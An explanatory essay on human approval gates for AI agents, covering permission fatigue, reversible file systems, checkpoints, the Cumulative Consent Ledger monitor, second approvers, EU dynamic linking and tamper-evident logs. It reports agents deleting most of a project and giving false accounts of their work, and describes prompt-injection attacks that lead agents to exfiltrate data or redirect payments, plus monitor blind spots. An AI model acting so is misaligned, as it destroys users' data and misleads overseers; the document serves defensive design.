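For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Since people tend to overstate their own diligence, the share who read carefully may be lower than reported.

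One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests. Others blamed deadlines. One said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

The same survey suggests that people ration their attention. About three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to handle hundreds of prompts, but people have to decide whether a request deserves attention before they have read it properly. They therefore rely on whether it looks familiar, and will give the least attention to a harmful command that resembles the last thirty harmless ones.

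*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found less care in a smaller group. Only three of its 16 participants, all users of AI agents, said they read consent prompts carefully. Thirteen said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure, so a system that learns a user's preferences from past approvals could turn careless ones into a lasting rule.

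### When people switch the gate off

Some users remove the interruption altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing file access. The reports include 158 incidents with confirmed harm, along with demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone. Among cases where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss of at least some data or another irreversible effect.

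The researchers looked for causes in the model, the surrounding software and the user's review, and a report could have several. User review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information about what the command would do. The 80 reports aren't evidence of how well people think when a gate stops them, because no gate stopped them. Zhong and colleagues argue that users let actions run without asking because they get so many prompts. One user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its protection against deletion so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

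We can't tell from these reports how often review succeeds, because people post about the agent that erased their drive but rarely about a command they read and refused. The reports do show that users can end up less safe with an annoying gate, which they switch off, than with a quieter one they would have kept. Switching off appears to be common, since Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

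### Why some browser warnings work

Warnings sometimes work. Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox during normal browsing in May and June 2013. Users ignored between 9% and 23% of the warnings about malicious software and phishing (the use of fake websites to steal passwords), although earlier laboratory studies had suggested that users ignore nearly all warnings.

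Browsers also warn users when they can't verify a website's identity. Firefox users continued past 33% of these warnings, and Chrome users past 70.2%. The important difference from the malware warnings may be accuracy. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, but an identity warning often meant only that somebody had set up a website badly, so people who had seen several false alarms had good reason to expect another.

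Most approval prompts resemble the identity warnings in that they usually interrupt a harmless action. Refusing one also holds up the user's own work, whereas somebody who leaves a suspicious website can often find another. The low rates for malware warnings therefore don't apply to a gate that stops every command, though they might apply to one that appears a few times a year and usually flags a real danger.

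Akhawe and Felt also found signs of thought among people who continued. Firefox offered to remember a user's exception for a website, with the box already ticked, and users unticked it 21.3% of the time, apparently because they wanted to visit the site once without trusting it permanently. At a gate, too, the choice between "yes" and "yes, and don't ask again" can reveal more about whether the approver stopped to think than the approval itself.

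### Fewer prompts

The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing a dialog more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to about a third. If frequency causes the problem, removing pointless prompts should make people pay more attention to those that remain.

Yan's study tested two ways of doing this. One group decided on all 18 actions. For a second group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and sent ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. A third group set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

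| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when the user was asked | Overreach blocked in total | Time spent per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model removes some prompts | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User writes rules first | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Fewer prompts did not seem to make people more careful, since they did not refuse more of the overreach. In the second group, seven of every ten prompts concerned an action the user had not requested, and people approved nearly half of those actions. The third group did worst, approving two thirds of the overreach that reached them. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to the prompt. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this.

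The experiment is a limited test of habituation. Its 18 prompts are too few to show what happens after fifty. Yan also recruited some of the third group after random assignment had ended, and its members saw only the actions that their own rules sent to them. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Most people in every group were happy to allow a call to the airport to confirm a flight, even though it was outside the task. Permanently deleting an old work timesheet is closer to the irreversible actions that gates are for, and 12 of the 34 people who decided on every action approved it.

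The results still suggest that removing prompts saves effort but does not automatically improve people's judgment on the prompts that remain. Fewer prompts may keep that judgment from declining over a long session, and they give users less reason to switch the gate off.

Zhong and colleagues reduce approval prompts by making more actions reversible. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts or discards them, so the agent can delete or overwrite files without asking. YoloFS still requires approval before an agent reads sensitive files, such as a private key, because a leak can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the ordinary setup and needed less input from the user. In eight of 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the user could still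 review the changes and discard them.

YoloFS moves deliberation to the end of the job, when the user can see what changed. That is a better time to decide, but the final review could become another routine click. YoloFS can't undo an email or a payment once it has left the machine, so those actions still need a gate beforehand.

### Plans and checkpoints

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Wang and colleagues note that plans and displays of proposed file edits give approvers the most information. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. The user also sees a plan before the work starts, when they still have the goal in mind and aren't waiting for a particular command to finish.

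Even when a plan is sound, a later step can go wrong. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) looked for an approach between checking every step and checking only at the end. They first watched eight people use agents for tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. When participants found a mistake, they typically read back through the agent's steps from the beginning, corrected the first error and had the agent redo everything after it. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

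The researchers treated the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. Every check takes time, but an early mistake that nobody notices wastes all the steps built on it. Their model places checks to minimize the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time.

This is good evidence that checks at chosen points can be less tiresome and more useful than a single check at the end. But Zhou and colleagues measured time and preference, and their model assumes that the agent can redo a bad step. An irreversible step can't be redone, so it needs a check immediately before it, even if the model would place the next check five steps later. A sensible arrangement would use plans and checkpoints to keep the work on course, and a separate gate just before the payment or deletion itself.

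### Typing, variety and delay

Some software makes approval harder on purpose. With typed confirmation, the button stays inactive until the user types something, often the name of what they are about to delete. Designers hope users will notice the name as they type it.

Extra effort alone does not seem to achieve much. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, but Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users did not dismiss them less often. Firefox's identity warning took three clicks, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third, because they had already decided to proceed.

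Effort may be more useful when it directs people to the fact that matters. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested dialogs that drew attention to the most important information. Some changed only the appearance, while others temporarily blocked the risky response. The blocking dialogs did better than an ordinary dialog at getting people to act on the information. Vance and colleagues report that, in the same research, only 14% of people immediately noticed when the contents changed after a rapid series of identical dialogs.

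What users have to type at a gate therefore matters. If it is always "DELETE", typing it will become a habit as quickly as clicking did. Typing the database's name is better because the name changes with the action, and a developer who meant to delete a test copy may notice the word "production". The finance manager would do better to enter the account number from the company's own records, because the software could then stop him if it didn't match the new number on the invoice. Copying the number from the invoice would not help, since that number is the fraudster's.

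The evidence for varying the prompt's appearance is stronger. In the app experiment by Vance and colleagues, one group of students saw a warning whose look kept changing, sometimes with animation. Over three weeks, the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% to 76%, compared with a fall from 87% to 55% in the group whose warning stayed the same.

This result applies only partly to gates. The warnings listed permissions in ordinary words, and the students had learned which four to refuse, so they only had to notice the words to decide correctly. Variety can restore attention, but it can't help a developer judge whether an unfamiliar command is safe. It's also unclear whether it would keep working at fifty prompts a session instead of five a day.

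An enforced delay keeps the approval button inactive for a few seconds, or holds the action for hours. Some evidence suggests that people decide too fast. Among Chrome users shown an identity warning, 47% of those who continued did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds. But this doesn't show that waiting would have changed anyone's mind. Those who continued may have been quicker because they had already decided, in which case a countdown would only have delayed them.

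Longer delays have the same weakness. As the code reviewers studied by Yu and colleagues gained experience, the typical time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, while their comments became fewer and shorter. The most likely explanation is that submissions spent longer in a queue. A log that recorded only waiting time would have made those reviews look more thoughtful.

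The law uses delay both before and after an act. Some American states impose a waiting period of days between buying a gun and collecting it, while European consumers have a cooling-off period of 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. A cooling-off period suits reversible actions, and YoloFS offers something similar for an agent's changes to files. It can't help with a settled payment or a published secret, so in those cases the wait has to come before the action.

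A waiting period at a gate is most useful when somebody uses the time. If the company holds the first payment to any new account until the next morning, the finance manager can call the supplier that afternoon.

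## Protection: can the approver see what the action will do?

Even an attentive approver can allow a harmful action if the approval prompt leaves out what matters or an outsider has made the action look harmless.

### What the prompt leaves out

Most prompts show a command, which may reveal little about its effect. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine step in installing software. Approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in `setup.py`, which the prompt doesn't display. Some long commands do show the whole action on the screen, but few people can work out what it does.

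Even a complete list of effects may not be enough. Wang and colleagues consider a request to delete all the temporary files in a project folder. Software can list the files, but whether anyone will miss them depends on how the user works. This is a good reason to have a person approve the deletion, and to show that person the file names as well as the command.

An outsider can also influence what the agent proposes. Agents read emails, web pages and documents, and language models don't reliably distinguish material to work on from instructions to follow. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that material. If the agent follows them, the attacker's action reaches the approver as a request from the user's own assistant. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with compromised agents, and only 8.6% noticed the deception.

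### Why more detail may not help

Many agents display a trace, a running record of their steps and their reasons for taking them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find errors using a trace. They ran three studies, each with 12 participants, on Magentic-UI, a research system that operates a web browser.

In the first study, employees of a large technology company gave the agent three tasks. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, according to the trace, the agent had added three items to the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two.

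The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished task. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process seemed reasonable. A summary organized around the task's requirements worked best, so the third study tested a new interface based on that idea. Participants found errors faster than with the original trace, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest gain. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, which is a reason for caution about judging an approval screen by how well informed its users feel.

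*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. In its study, people worked on programming tasks with an agent, and some tasks contained a defect with no obvious signs. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the agent's work. Behavioral oversight is what they visibly did to check it. Effective oversight is whether they found and dealt with the defect, and a gate protects its approver only if oversight is effective.

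### When every step is allowed

Some actions look harmless even when the approval prompt describes them accurately. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note containing an attacker's instructions, copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and asks to send that file to the auditor.

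The user has permitted the agent to send files and has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The problem is what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because nobody can recognize it without connecting the proposed action to earlier events. By contrast, a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the call itself.

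Salerno and colleagues similarly conclude from their interviews and survey that permission systems should separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and should keep limits in place when the agent changes its plan. In the auditor example, the agent had permission to send a file, but the user had not asked it to send that data.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, on four principles:

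- **Restate the user's intent.** The screen quotes the original restriction exactly, so the approver doesn't have to remember it.
- **Bind the review to the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from a record of the call, not from the agent's description of it.
- **Compose the consequence.** A single statement combines the pending action with the earlier events that matter to it.
- **Keep every claim checkable.** The approver can open the events behind the statement, and the screen marks any gaps in the evidence.

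In the auditor example, the statement above the buttons begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows," and adds that sending the file would transfer it to the approved auditor. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the approver still has to compare the statement with the instruction to send only summary totals.

The statement comes from monitoring software that records the agent's calls and their effects but ignores the agent's own account of them. The monitor tracks each file's ancestry, meaning the sources that may have contributed to it. When the agent writes a new file, that file inherits the ancestry of every input. Some of these sources may not have contributed anything, but the monitor keeps them to avoid missing sensitive data. It then compares the pending action's likely effect with the user's restrictions and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or, if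 the record is incomplete, unknown.

### Eighty people and 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, with 20 participants per screen. Each participant made 12 decisions, for a total of 960, and half of the requests violated the user's restrictions. The first screen, a plain prompt, gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact values in the call. The third, a log, added the user's restrictions and a full chronological history. The fourth, a ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organized them around the action's consequence.

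| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 1.26 |
| Exact values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 1.45 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 1.60 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 1.77 |

Compared with the plain prompt, the ledger cut unsafe approvals by more than half, but decisions took twice as long and people approved fewer legitimate requests. Part of the improvement could therefore come from people being more reluctant to approve anything, rather than better at recognizing unsafe requests.

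The last column, calculated from the two approval rates, separates these effects using signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory assumes that each request seems more or less suspicious to the approver, who refuses anything above a personal cutoff. Unsafe requests seem more suspicious on average, but some legitimate requests seem more suspicious than some unsafe ones. An approver who lowers the cutoff therefore refuses more requests of both kinds without getting any better at telling them apart.

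The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average suspiciousness of unsafe requests and that of legitimate ones. It equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of unsafe requests that people refuse and F is the share of legitimate requests that they refuse. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. If people refuse both kinds of request equally often, d′ is zero, however cautious they are.

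With the plain prompt, people refused 45.0% of unsafe requests and 8.3% of legitimate ones. The corresponding z values are −0.126 and −1.383, so d′ is −0.126 + 1.383, or about 1.26. With the ledger, the refusal rates were 75.8% and 14.2%, so d′ is 0.701 + 1.073, or about 1.77. People using the ledger were better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones and also more willing to refuse.

If people with the plain prompt had refused as many legitimate requests as those with the ledger, but had been no better at telling legitimate requests from unsafe ones, we estimate they would still have approved about 43% of the unsafe ones. So greater reluctance accounts for about 12 of the 31 percentage points by which unsafe approvals fell, and better judgment for the other 19. These figures are approximate because they pool people who probably had different cutoffs for approving a request.

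Most of the fall came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals dropped by 22.5 points between the plain prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 between the log and the ledger. The second difference tests the ledger's design, since both screens contained the same facts, but it remains uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8. The gap in d′ is just as uncertain, at 0.17 with a standard error of about 0.27 even if we treat all the decisions as independent.

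The ledger did not help in the most complex cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. In these cases, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

Approvers at work would also see far fewer violations than these volunteers, who saw unsafe requests half the time. If only one request in 100 were unsafe and people refused at the same rates, those using the ledger would refuse about 18 legitimate requests for every unsafe one. The ratio would be almost the same with the plain prompt. With so many false alarms, people would probably become habituated and refuse less often.

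### Trusting the monitor

The volunteers saw correct statements, but a company using the ledger would depend on the monitor to find the relevant facts. In a separate test with 120 violations, the monitor flagged 107, missed seven and classified six as unknown. When Hossain and colleagues used it to block violations and unknowns automatically, successful attacks on one agent fell from 52 to six out of 120. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks with blocking and 104 without it. Both agents in the test ran on small models, so these rates may not carry over to stronger ones.

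The monitor normally detected 86.2% of cumulative violations, but only 20.0% when the researchers removed its record of earlier events and 37.5% when they removed the comparison with the user's restrictions. A generic warning about sending files outside the company is therefore a poor substitute for checking what the user said about this task.

When Hossain and colleagues withheld some of the data about the agent's activity, detection of cumulative violations fell to 63.8%. Blocking every unknown case then reduced completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%. They suggest sending unknown cases to a person with a description of the missing evidence. They also want a study in which some of the ledger's statements are wrong, since a false summary that sounds certain could mislead people who would have been suspicious of a plain prompt.

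A simpler way to connect related actions is to review them together, as YoloFS does with file changes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends such a review after each logical unit of work. In the auditor example, a reviewer might notice the raw rows while looking at the new file, provided the software held the email until the review.

An approval also has to be tied to the action on the screen, because showing the right action is useless if the software then runs a different one.

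### Why the law distrusts interested witnesses

A company can also ask a second person to approve an action. The closest counterpart in law is the attesting witness, who watches someone sign a will and then signs it too. In an extract in Open Casebook's *Wills and Intestacy*, John Langbein explains that witnesses should be disinterested so that they have no motive to coerce or deceive the person making the will.

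The law used to enforce this in a way that hurt innocent people. Common-law courts did not let people testify if they stood to gain from a case, according to Chest of Books' *Competency of witnesses*, from an older treatise on property. A small gift to a witness could therefore invalidate the whole will. Legislatures responded by canceling the gift and letting the witness testify. In England, the Wills Act 1837 does this in a section headed *Gifts to an attesting witness to be void*, which also covers gifts to the witness's husband or wife.

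The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025), a set of reform proposals for England and Wales, would extend the rule to a witness's unmarried partner and to anyone who signs the will on the maker's behalf. The Law Commission considers it inconsistent to restrict gifts to witnesses but not to someone who signs for the maker, because the conflict of interest is similar. Under the proposals, a court could allow a gift if that would be just and reasonable, given how the person had behaved.

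The Washington State Legislature chose a milder rule. If a witness to a will receives a gift under it, the law presumes that the witness obtained the gift by pressure or fraud, unless two other witnesses have no interest in the will. A witness who can't disprove this keeps no more than they would have received without the will.

Having several witnesses doesn't help if they all have conflicts of interest. LexPlug's *In Re Estate of Watts* summarizes an Illinois case in which all three witnesses to a will were due to inherit under it. The court refused to let them support one another's gifts and voided all the gifts to them.

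A gate needs a wider definition of an interest than the law's. In the Illinois Appellate Court's *Williams v. Hardy* (1991), the test is whether the witness will gain or lose money. A colleague who needs the payment to go out today so that a delivery arrives has no financial stake in the supplier's bank account, but still has a reason not to look too closely. So does whoever set up the agent's task and would be embarrassed by a mistake in it.

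A second approver also has to check whether the finance manager should have clicked "Approve", not just confirm that he did. A witness to a will has less to do. LexBlog's *In re Estate of Berryman* reports that in March 2026 a New Jersey court rejected the argument that a witness must investigate whether someone pressured the person making the will. The witness only has to observe the signature and sign.

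Witnesses sometimes don't even see the person sign. In 1996 Homer Miller signed his will at a West Virginia bank, and an employee then carried it to two colleagues, who signed as witnesses. West Virginia's highest court held the will invalid. Two dissenting judges objected that nobody had alleged fraud or doubted what Miller wanted. The equivalent at an approval gate would be a colleague who approves a payment because the finance manager already has.

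### Independent checks in hospitals

Hospitals have long experience with second approvers. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it to a patient. In an independent check, each nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the other's answer. If one nurse instead says, "This is five milligrams of morphine, can you check it?", the other expects to see that and may think they do even when the drug or dose is different.

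In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses, but the nurses carried one out for only 36. For another 3,296, a second nurse checked the dose after hearing some of the details from the first. Including minor departures from procedure, there were about 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. A check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average.

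These results are strong evidence against assuming that a second person adds protection, but almost no evidence about independent checks, because there were so few. Where double-checking was optional, the doses nurses chose to double-check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for those they didn't. Nurses may check more carefully when they have doubts themselves, but the doses they chose may also have differed in other ways.

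Other evidence is more favorable. In a randomized simulation, seven of the 21 pairs of nurses told to double-check found the planted errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs in the single-check group, though two thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed them. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of hospital records, links double-checking with lower odds that an error was harmful. This doesn't show that the checking was responsible, since wards that double-check may be more careful in other ways.

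A record that two people checked something is weak evidence of how they did it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on the practice, warns that a documented check may not have been independent or attentive. In the hospital simulation *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants typically performed only one of the seven parts of a double-check. Two people named in an approval log could also have skipped parts of the check, paid little attention, or relied on each other's judgment.

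A second approver who decides independently could catch most of the unsafe requests that the first one misses. One person using the ledger approved 24.2% of unsafe requests. If two such people decided independently and both had to approve, about 6% would get through. They would also block 26% of legitimate requests, compared with 14% for one person, so a second approver makes most sense for actions that are rare and harmful to get wrong.

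The calculation fails if both people rely on the same misleading screen. In the auditor example, two careful people shown the plain prompt would see the same permitted recipient and ordinary file name. Both would probably approve, and adding a third person would hardly help.

### Checking the supplier's new account

The €18,400 payment could become a cumulative violation. Suppose the agent reads a fraudster's email giving new bank details for the supplier and updates the supplier's record, which it has permission to do. Two weeks later, it proposes to pay the invoice. The finance manager sees the supplier's name, the correct amount and a note that the account matches the company's records. All of this is accurate, but the account matches only because the agent copied the fraudster's details into the records.

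A screen based on the ledger's principles would quote the company's rule that somebody must verify any new account before the first payment. It would display this text above the buttons: "This account number came from an email on 3 March. Earlier payments to this supplier went to a different account." The finance manager could open the email and the payment history to check. He would then know that the account needed verifying, though he still wouldn't know who owned it.

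A second approver could check whether the new account number belongs to the supplier if the software shows her the supplier's name but hides the account number. She should call the supplier on the phone number the company already had, ask for the account number, and type in what she hears so that the software can compare it with the hidden one. If she instead reads out the account number from the invoice and asks whether it is correct, a busy clerk at the supplier may agree without checking.

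The company also has to choose the right second approver. The buyer who deals with the supplier may know that it really has changed banks, so the finance manager should ask him. But if the buyer needs this payment to go out so that his order arrives, his approval shouldn't count as the second one. English law similarly lets a witness to a will testify about it but not inherit under it.

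## Evidence and responsibility: what an approval record proves

Suppose the finance manager clicked "Approve" and the €18,400 went to a fraudster. Three months later the company and its bank are arguing over the loss, and the finance manager says he never agreed to pay that account. The approval log contains his name and a time, 14:05.

When people say that a user "approved" an action, they may mean any of five things. A plain log is good evidence of only the first, so whether it settles a dispute depends on what someone needs to prove.

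| Fact to prove | What a plain log offers | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody pressed "Approve" | An entry with a time | The same entry, stored where nobody can quietly edit it |
| It was the finance manager | The name on the account in use | A fingerprint or a code from his phone at the moment of approval |
| The screen displayed the new account number | Usually nothing | A saved copy of what the screen displayed |
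| He approved this payment and no other | The type of operation, perhaps with its values | A code calculated from the payment's details |
| He understood what he was approving | Nothing | Indirect signs, such as a reason in his own words |

Even the first fact is less certain than it looks. Some agents operate a computer by moving its mouse and could press "Approve" themselves if the prompt appeared on a screen they controlled. The second fact is also uncertain, because a colleague may have used the finance manager's computer while he was at lunch. Under European payment law, if a customer denies having authorized a payment, the bank's record that somebody used the customer's card or app is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized it.

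AWS recommends saving a document with the full context of the decision before notifying reviewers, as a record of what they could see. Reviewers who can't log in to the approval system get a link that soon expires, so the company has to keep the document itself. The document may still differ from what the reviewer saw on screen. For example, it could contain the full account number when the finance manager's phone cut off the last eight digits.

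Understanding is the hardest to prove because it leaves no trace. If one manager notices the new account and believes it is genuine, and another never looks at it, their approvals produce the same log entry. That entry therefore fails the standard in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*. Adding a box marked "I have read and understood" only records another click. Careful reading is unlikely when a manager answers within one second, but a slow answer is only weak evidence of it.

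AWS also suggests logging the reviewer's reasons. A reason such as "Rang the supplier on the old number and the account matches" is useful evidence because somebody can check it against the phone records. But an approver with forty payments to get through may type "fine" every time.

### Binding the approval to one payment

Software can do much more about the fourth fact. Binding ties an approval to the exact action on the screen, so that it permits nothing else. For the invoice, it could work like this:

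1. The agent proposes the payment, and the gate copies the details into a fixed request. The request contains the payee's name, the account number, the amount and a request number that the gate has never used before.
2. The gate builds the approval screen from this request, so the finance manager reads the same details that his approval will cover.
3. He approves on his phone, which holds a secret key that the agent can't use. The phone calculates a code from the key and all the details in the request.
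4. Just before the money leaves, the payment software checks the code against the payment it is about to make. If anything differs, it refuses to pay.
5. After paying, the software marks the request number as used, so the same approval can't release a second payment.

The calculation in the third step has the form

code = F(key, payee, account, amount, request number)

where F is a function whose result changes unpredictably if any of its inputs changes. If a bug turns €18,400 into €81,400, or an intruder replaces the account number, the old code no longer fits. Nobody can calculate a new one without the key, so the software has to go back to the finance manager.

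The code protects only the details that go into it. If it covered the supplier's name and the amount but not the account number, it would match a payment to either account. Likewise, an approval to email `report.csv` should cover the file's contents, because the agent could change them after the approval without changing the file's name.

Binding can also be too strict. If an approver agrees to delete a folder of temporary files and a program adds one more a second later, an approval tied to the exact list becomes void. Asking again would be safe, but people who are asked too often would learn to click through the prompts. There is little reason to relax the binding for a payment, since the amount and the account should not change between approval and transfer.

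The check also has to happen after any changes to the proposed call. AWS explains that on one of its agent services, the application may modify the call's values before running it. This is useful for correcting a date format, but if the application changes a value after the approval, the log will describe an action that never ran.

### The European rule for payments

Banks already use this method, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls dynamic linking. It builds on strong customer authentication, in which customers identify themselves with at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). This produces an authentication code that the bank may accept only once.

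For remote electronic payments, Article 5 adds four requirements:

- The payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee.
- The code must be specific to that amount and payee.
- The code that the bank accepts must correspond to the amount and payee that the payer originally agreed to.
- Any change to the amount or the payee must invalidate the code.

The preamble to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* gives the higher risk of fraud in remote payments as the reason. Amendments in 2022 and 2023 did not change Article 5.

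Article 5 also requires banks to protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering throughout the process. Without this protection, malicious software could display the supplier's account while the code covered the fraudster's. For devices that people use for many purposes, such as phones, Article 9 requires safeguards that include a separate secure environment for the payment software. An approval gate needs the same separation if the agent runs on the approver's computer.

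The regulation does not prescribe a technology, and the EBA, the EU's banking authority, has confirmed that the code need not be calculated on the payer's device. Where the key is kept affects what the code proves. If only the finance manager's phone holds the key, a valid code is strong evidence that somebody used his phone. If the bank's server holds it, the bank could have produced the code without him, so the evidence is only as good as the bank's controls over its server.

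Batch payments have weaker protection. When a payer approves several payments together, the code has to be specific to the total amount and the payees. Suppose the finance manager approves €10,000 for one supplier and €8,400 for another. If someone then moves €5,000 from the first payment to the second, the total and the payees stay the same, so the code could still be valid under the wording of the rule. A gate that accepts approval for an agent's whole plan should therefore tie the approval to the specific values of each step.

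Some payments need no strong authentication, including many of €30 or less and repeat payments of the same amount to the same payee. Companies may also use dedicated payment systems without it if regulators are satisfied that those systems are at least as secure. Payments to payees on a customer's trusted list can be exempt, but the customer must authenticate to create or change the list. The agent in the invoice example needed no such approval when it replaced the supplier's bank details in the company's records.

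Even perfect binding would not have stopped the fraud, because the finance manager approved the fraudster's account. Dynamic linking ensures that the bank makes the payment the payer agreed to, but the payer can still agree to pay the wrong person.

### Keeping the agent's account separate

An agent's account of its own actions can be wrong even when it is fluent, so it is not a reliable record of what happened. Jason Lemkin's agent produced a false statement that his database could not be restored, and the trace of the failed pizza order listed an item that was not in the cart. An attacker who has taken control of the agent through a hidden instruction may also control its account of events.

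The programs on either side of the agent are better sources. The gate can record the exact call and the approver's answer, and the payment software can record what it sent. The bank's statement provides a third record, from outside the company. If all three contain the same account number and amount, nobody needs to rely on the agent's version. Any difference between them helps locate the fault.

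The agent's explanation is still worth keeping because the finance manager may have relied on it. It is good evidence of what the manager read, but not of what happened.

The agent must also be unable to change the record. An agent with permission to delete files can delete a log stored among them, so the log should be kept in a system the agent cannot access. Companies also commonly give each entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so that removing or editing an entry breaks the chain of codes. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so the company should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as its auditor. The Law Commission's proposals for electronic wills similarly depend on a reliable system for keeping the document.

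### Who needs the evidence

The company may want to show that it did not approve something. When a customer denies approving a payment, current EU law requires the bank to prove that the payment was authenticated and accurately recorded, meaning roughly that somebody used the right credentials and the bank's systems worked. The Commission's proposal for a new law, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 55 Evidence on authorisation and execution of payment transactions* (2023), would require the bank to prove that the payment was authorized.

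This difference matters more with AI agents, because an agent that holds the company's credentials can authenticate a payment that no person has agreed to. The proposal is not yet law. Berryman (2026) reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, and that the European Parliament's second reading was still to come.

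Better evidence will not always help the customer. If the finance manager did approve the new account, a complete record strengthens the bank's case against the company. The record could still help him personally by showing that the change of account never appeared on the screen.

The agent's operator, meaning the business that supplies or runs it, by contrast wants to show that the customer approved the action. Because the operator has this interest and usually keeps the log, a code that only the customer's device could have produced is more convincing than an entry in the operator's database.

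An approval may not excuse the operator. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that harm from agents exceeding their instructions is now foreseeable, because the public already knows of such incidents. On this view, the operator can't escape liability by arguing that its agent behaved unpredictably. The paper cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. An operator could point to its approval gate as a reasonable precaution, but a court might decide that the gate offered no real protection if the log is full of approvals given within a second.

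People who deal with someone else's agent need evidence before they act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes digital credentials that would let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. In one example, an insurer's agent receives a claim from an agent that appears to represent a hospital. Without such a check, an impostor could submit false claims in the hospital's name.

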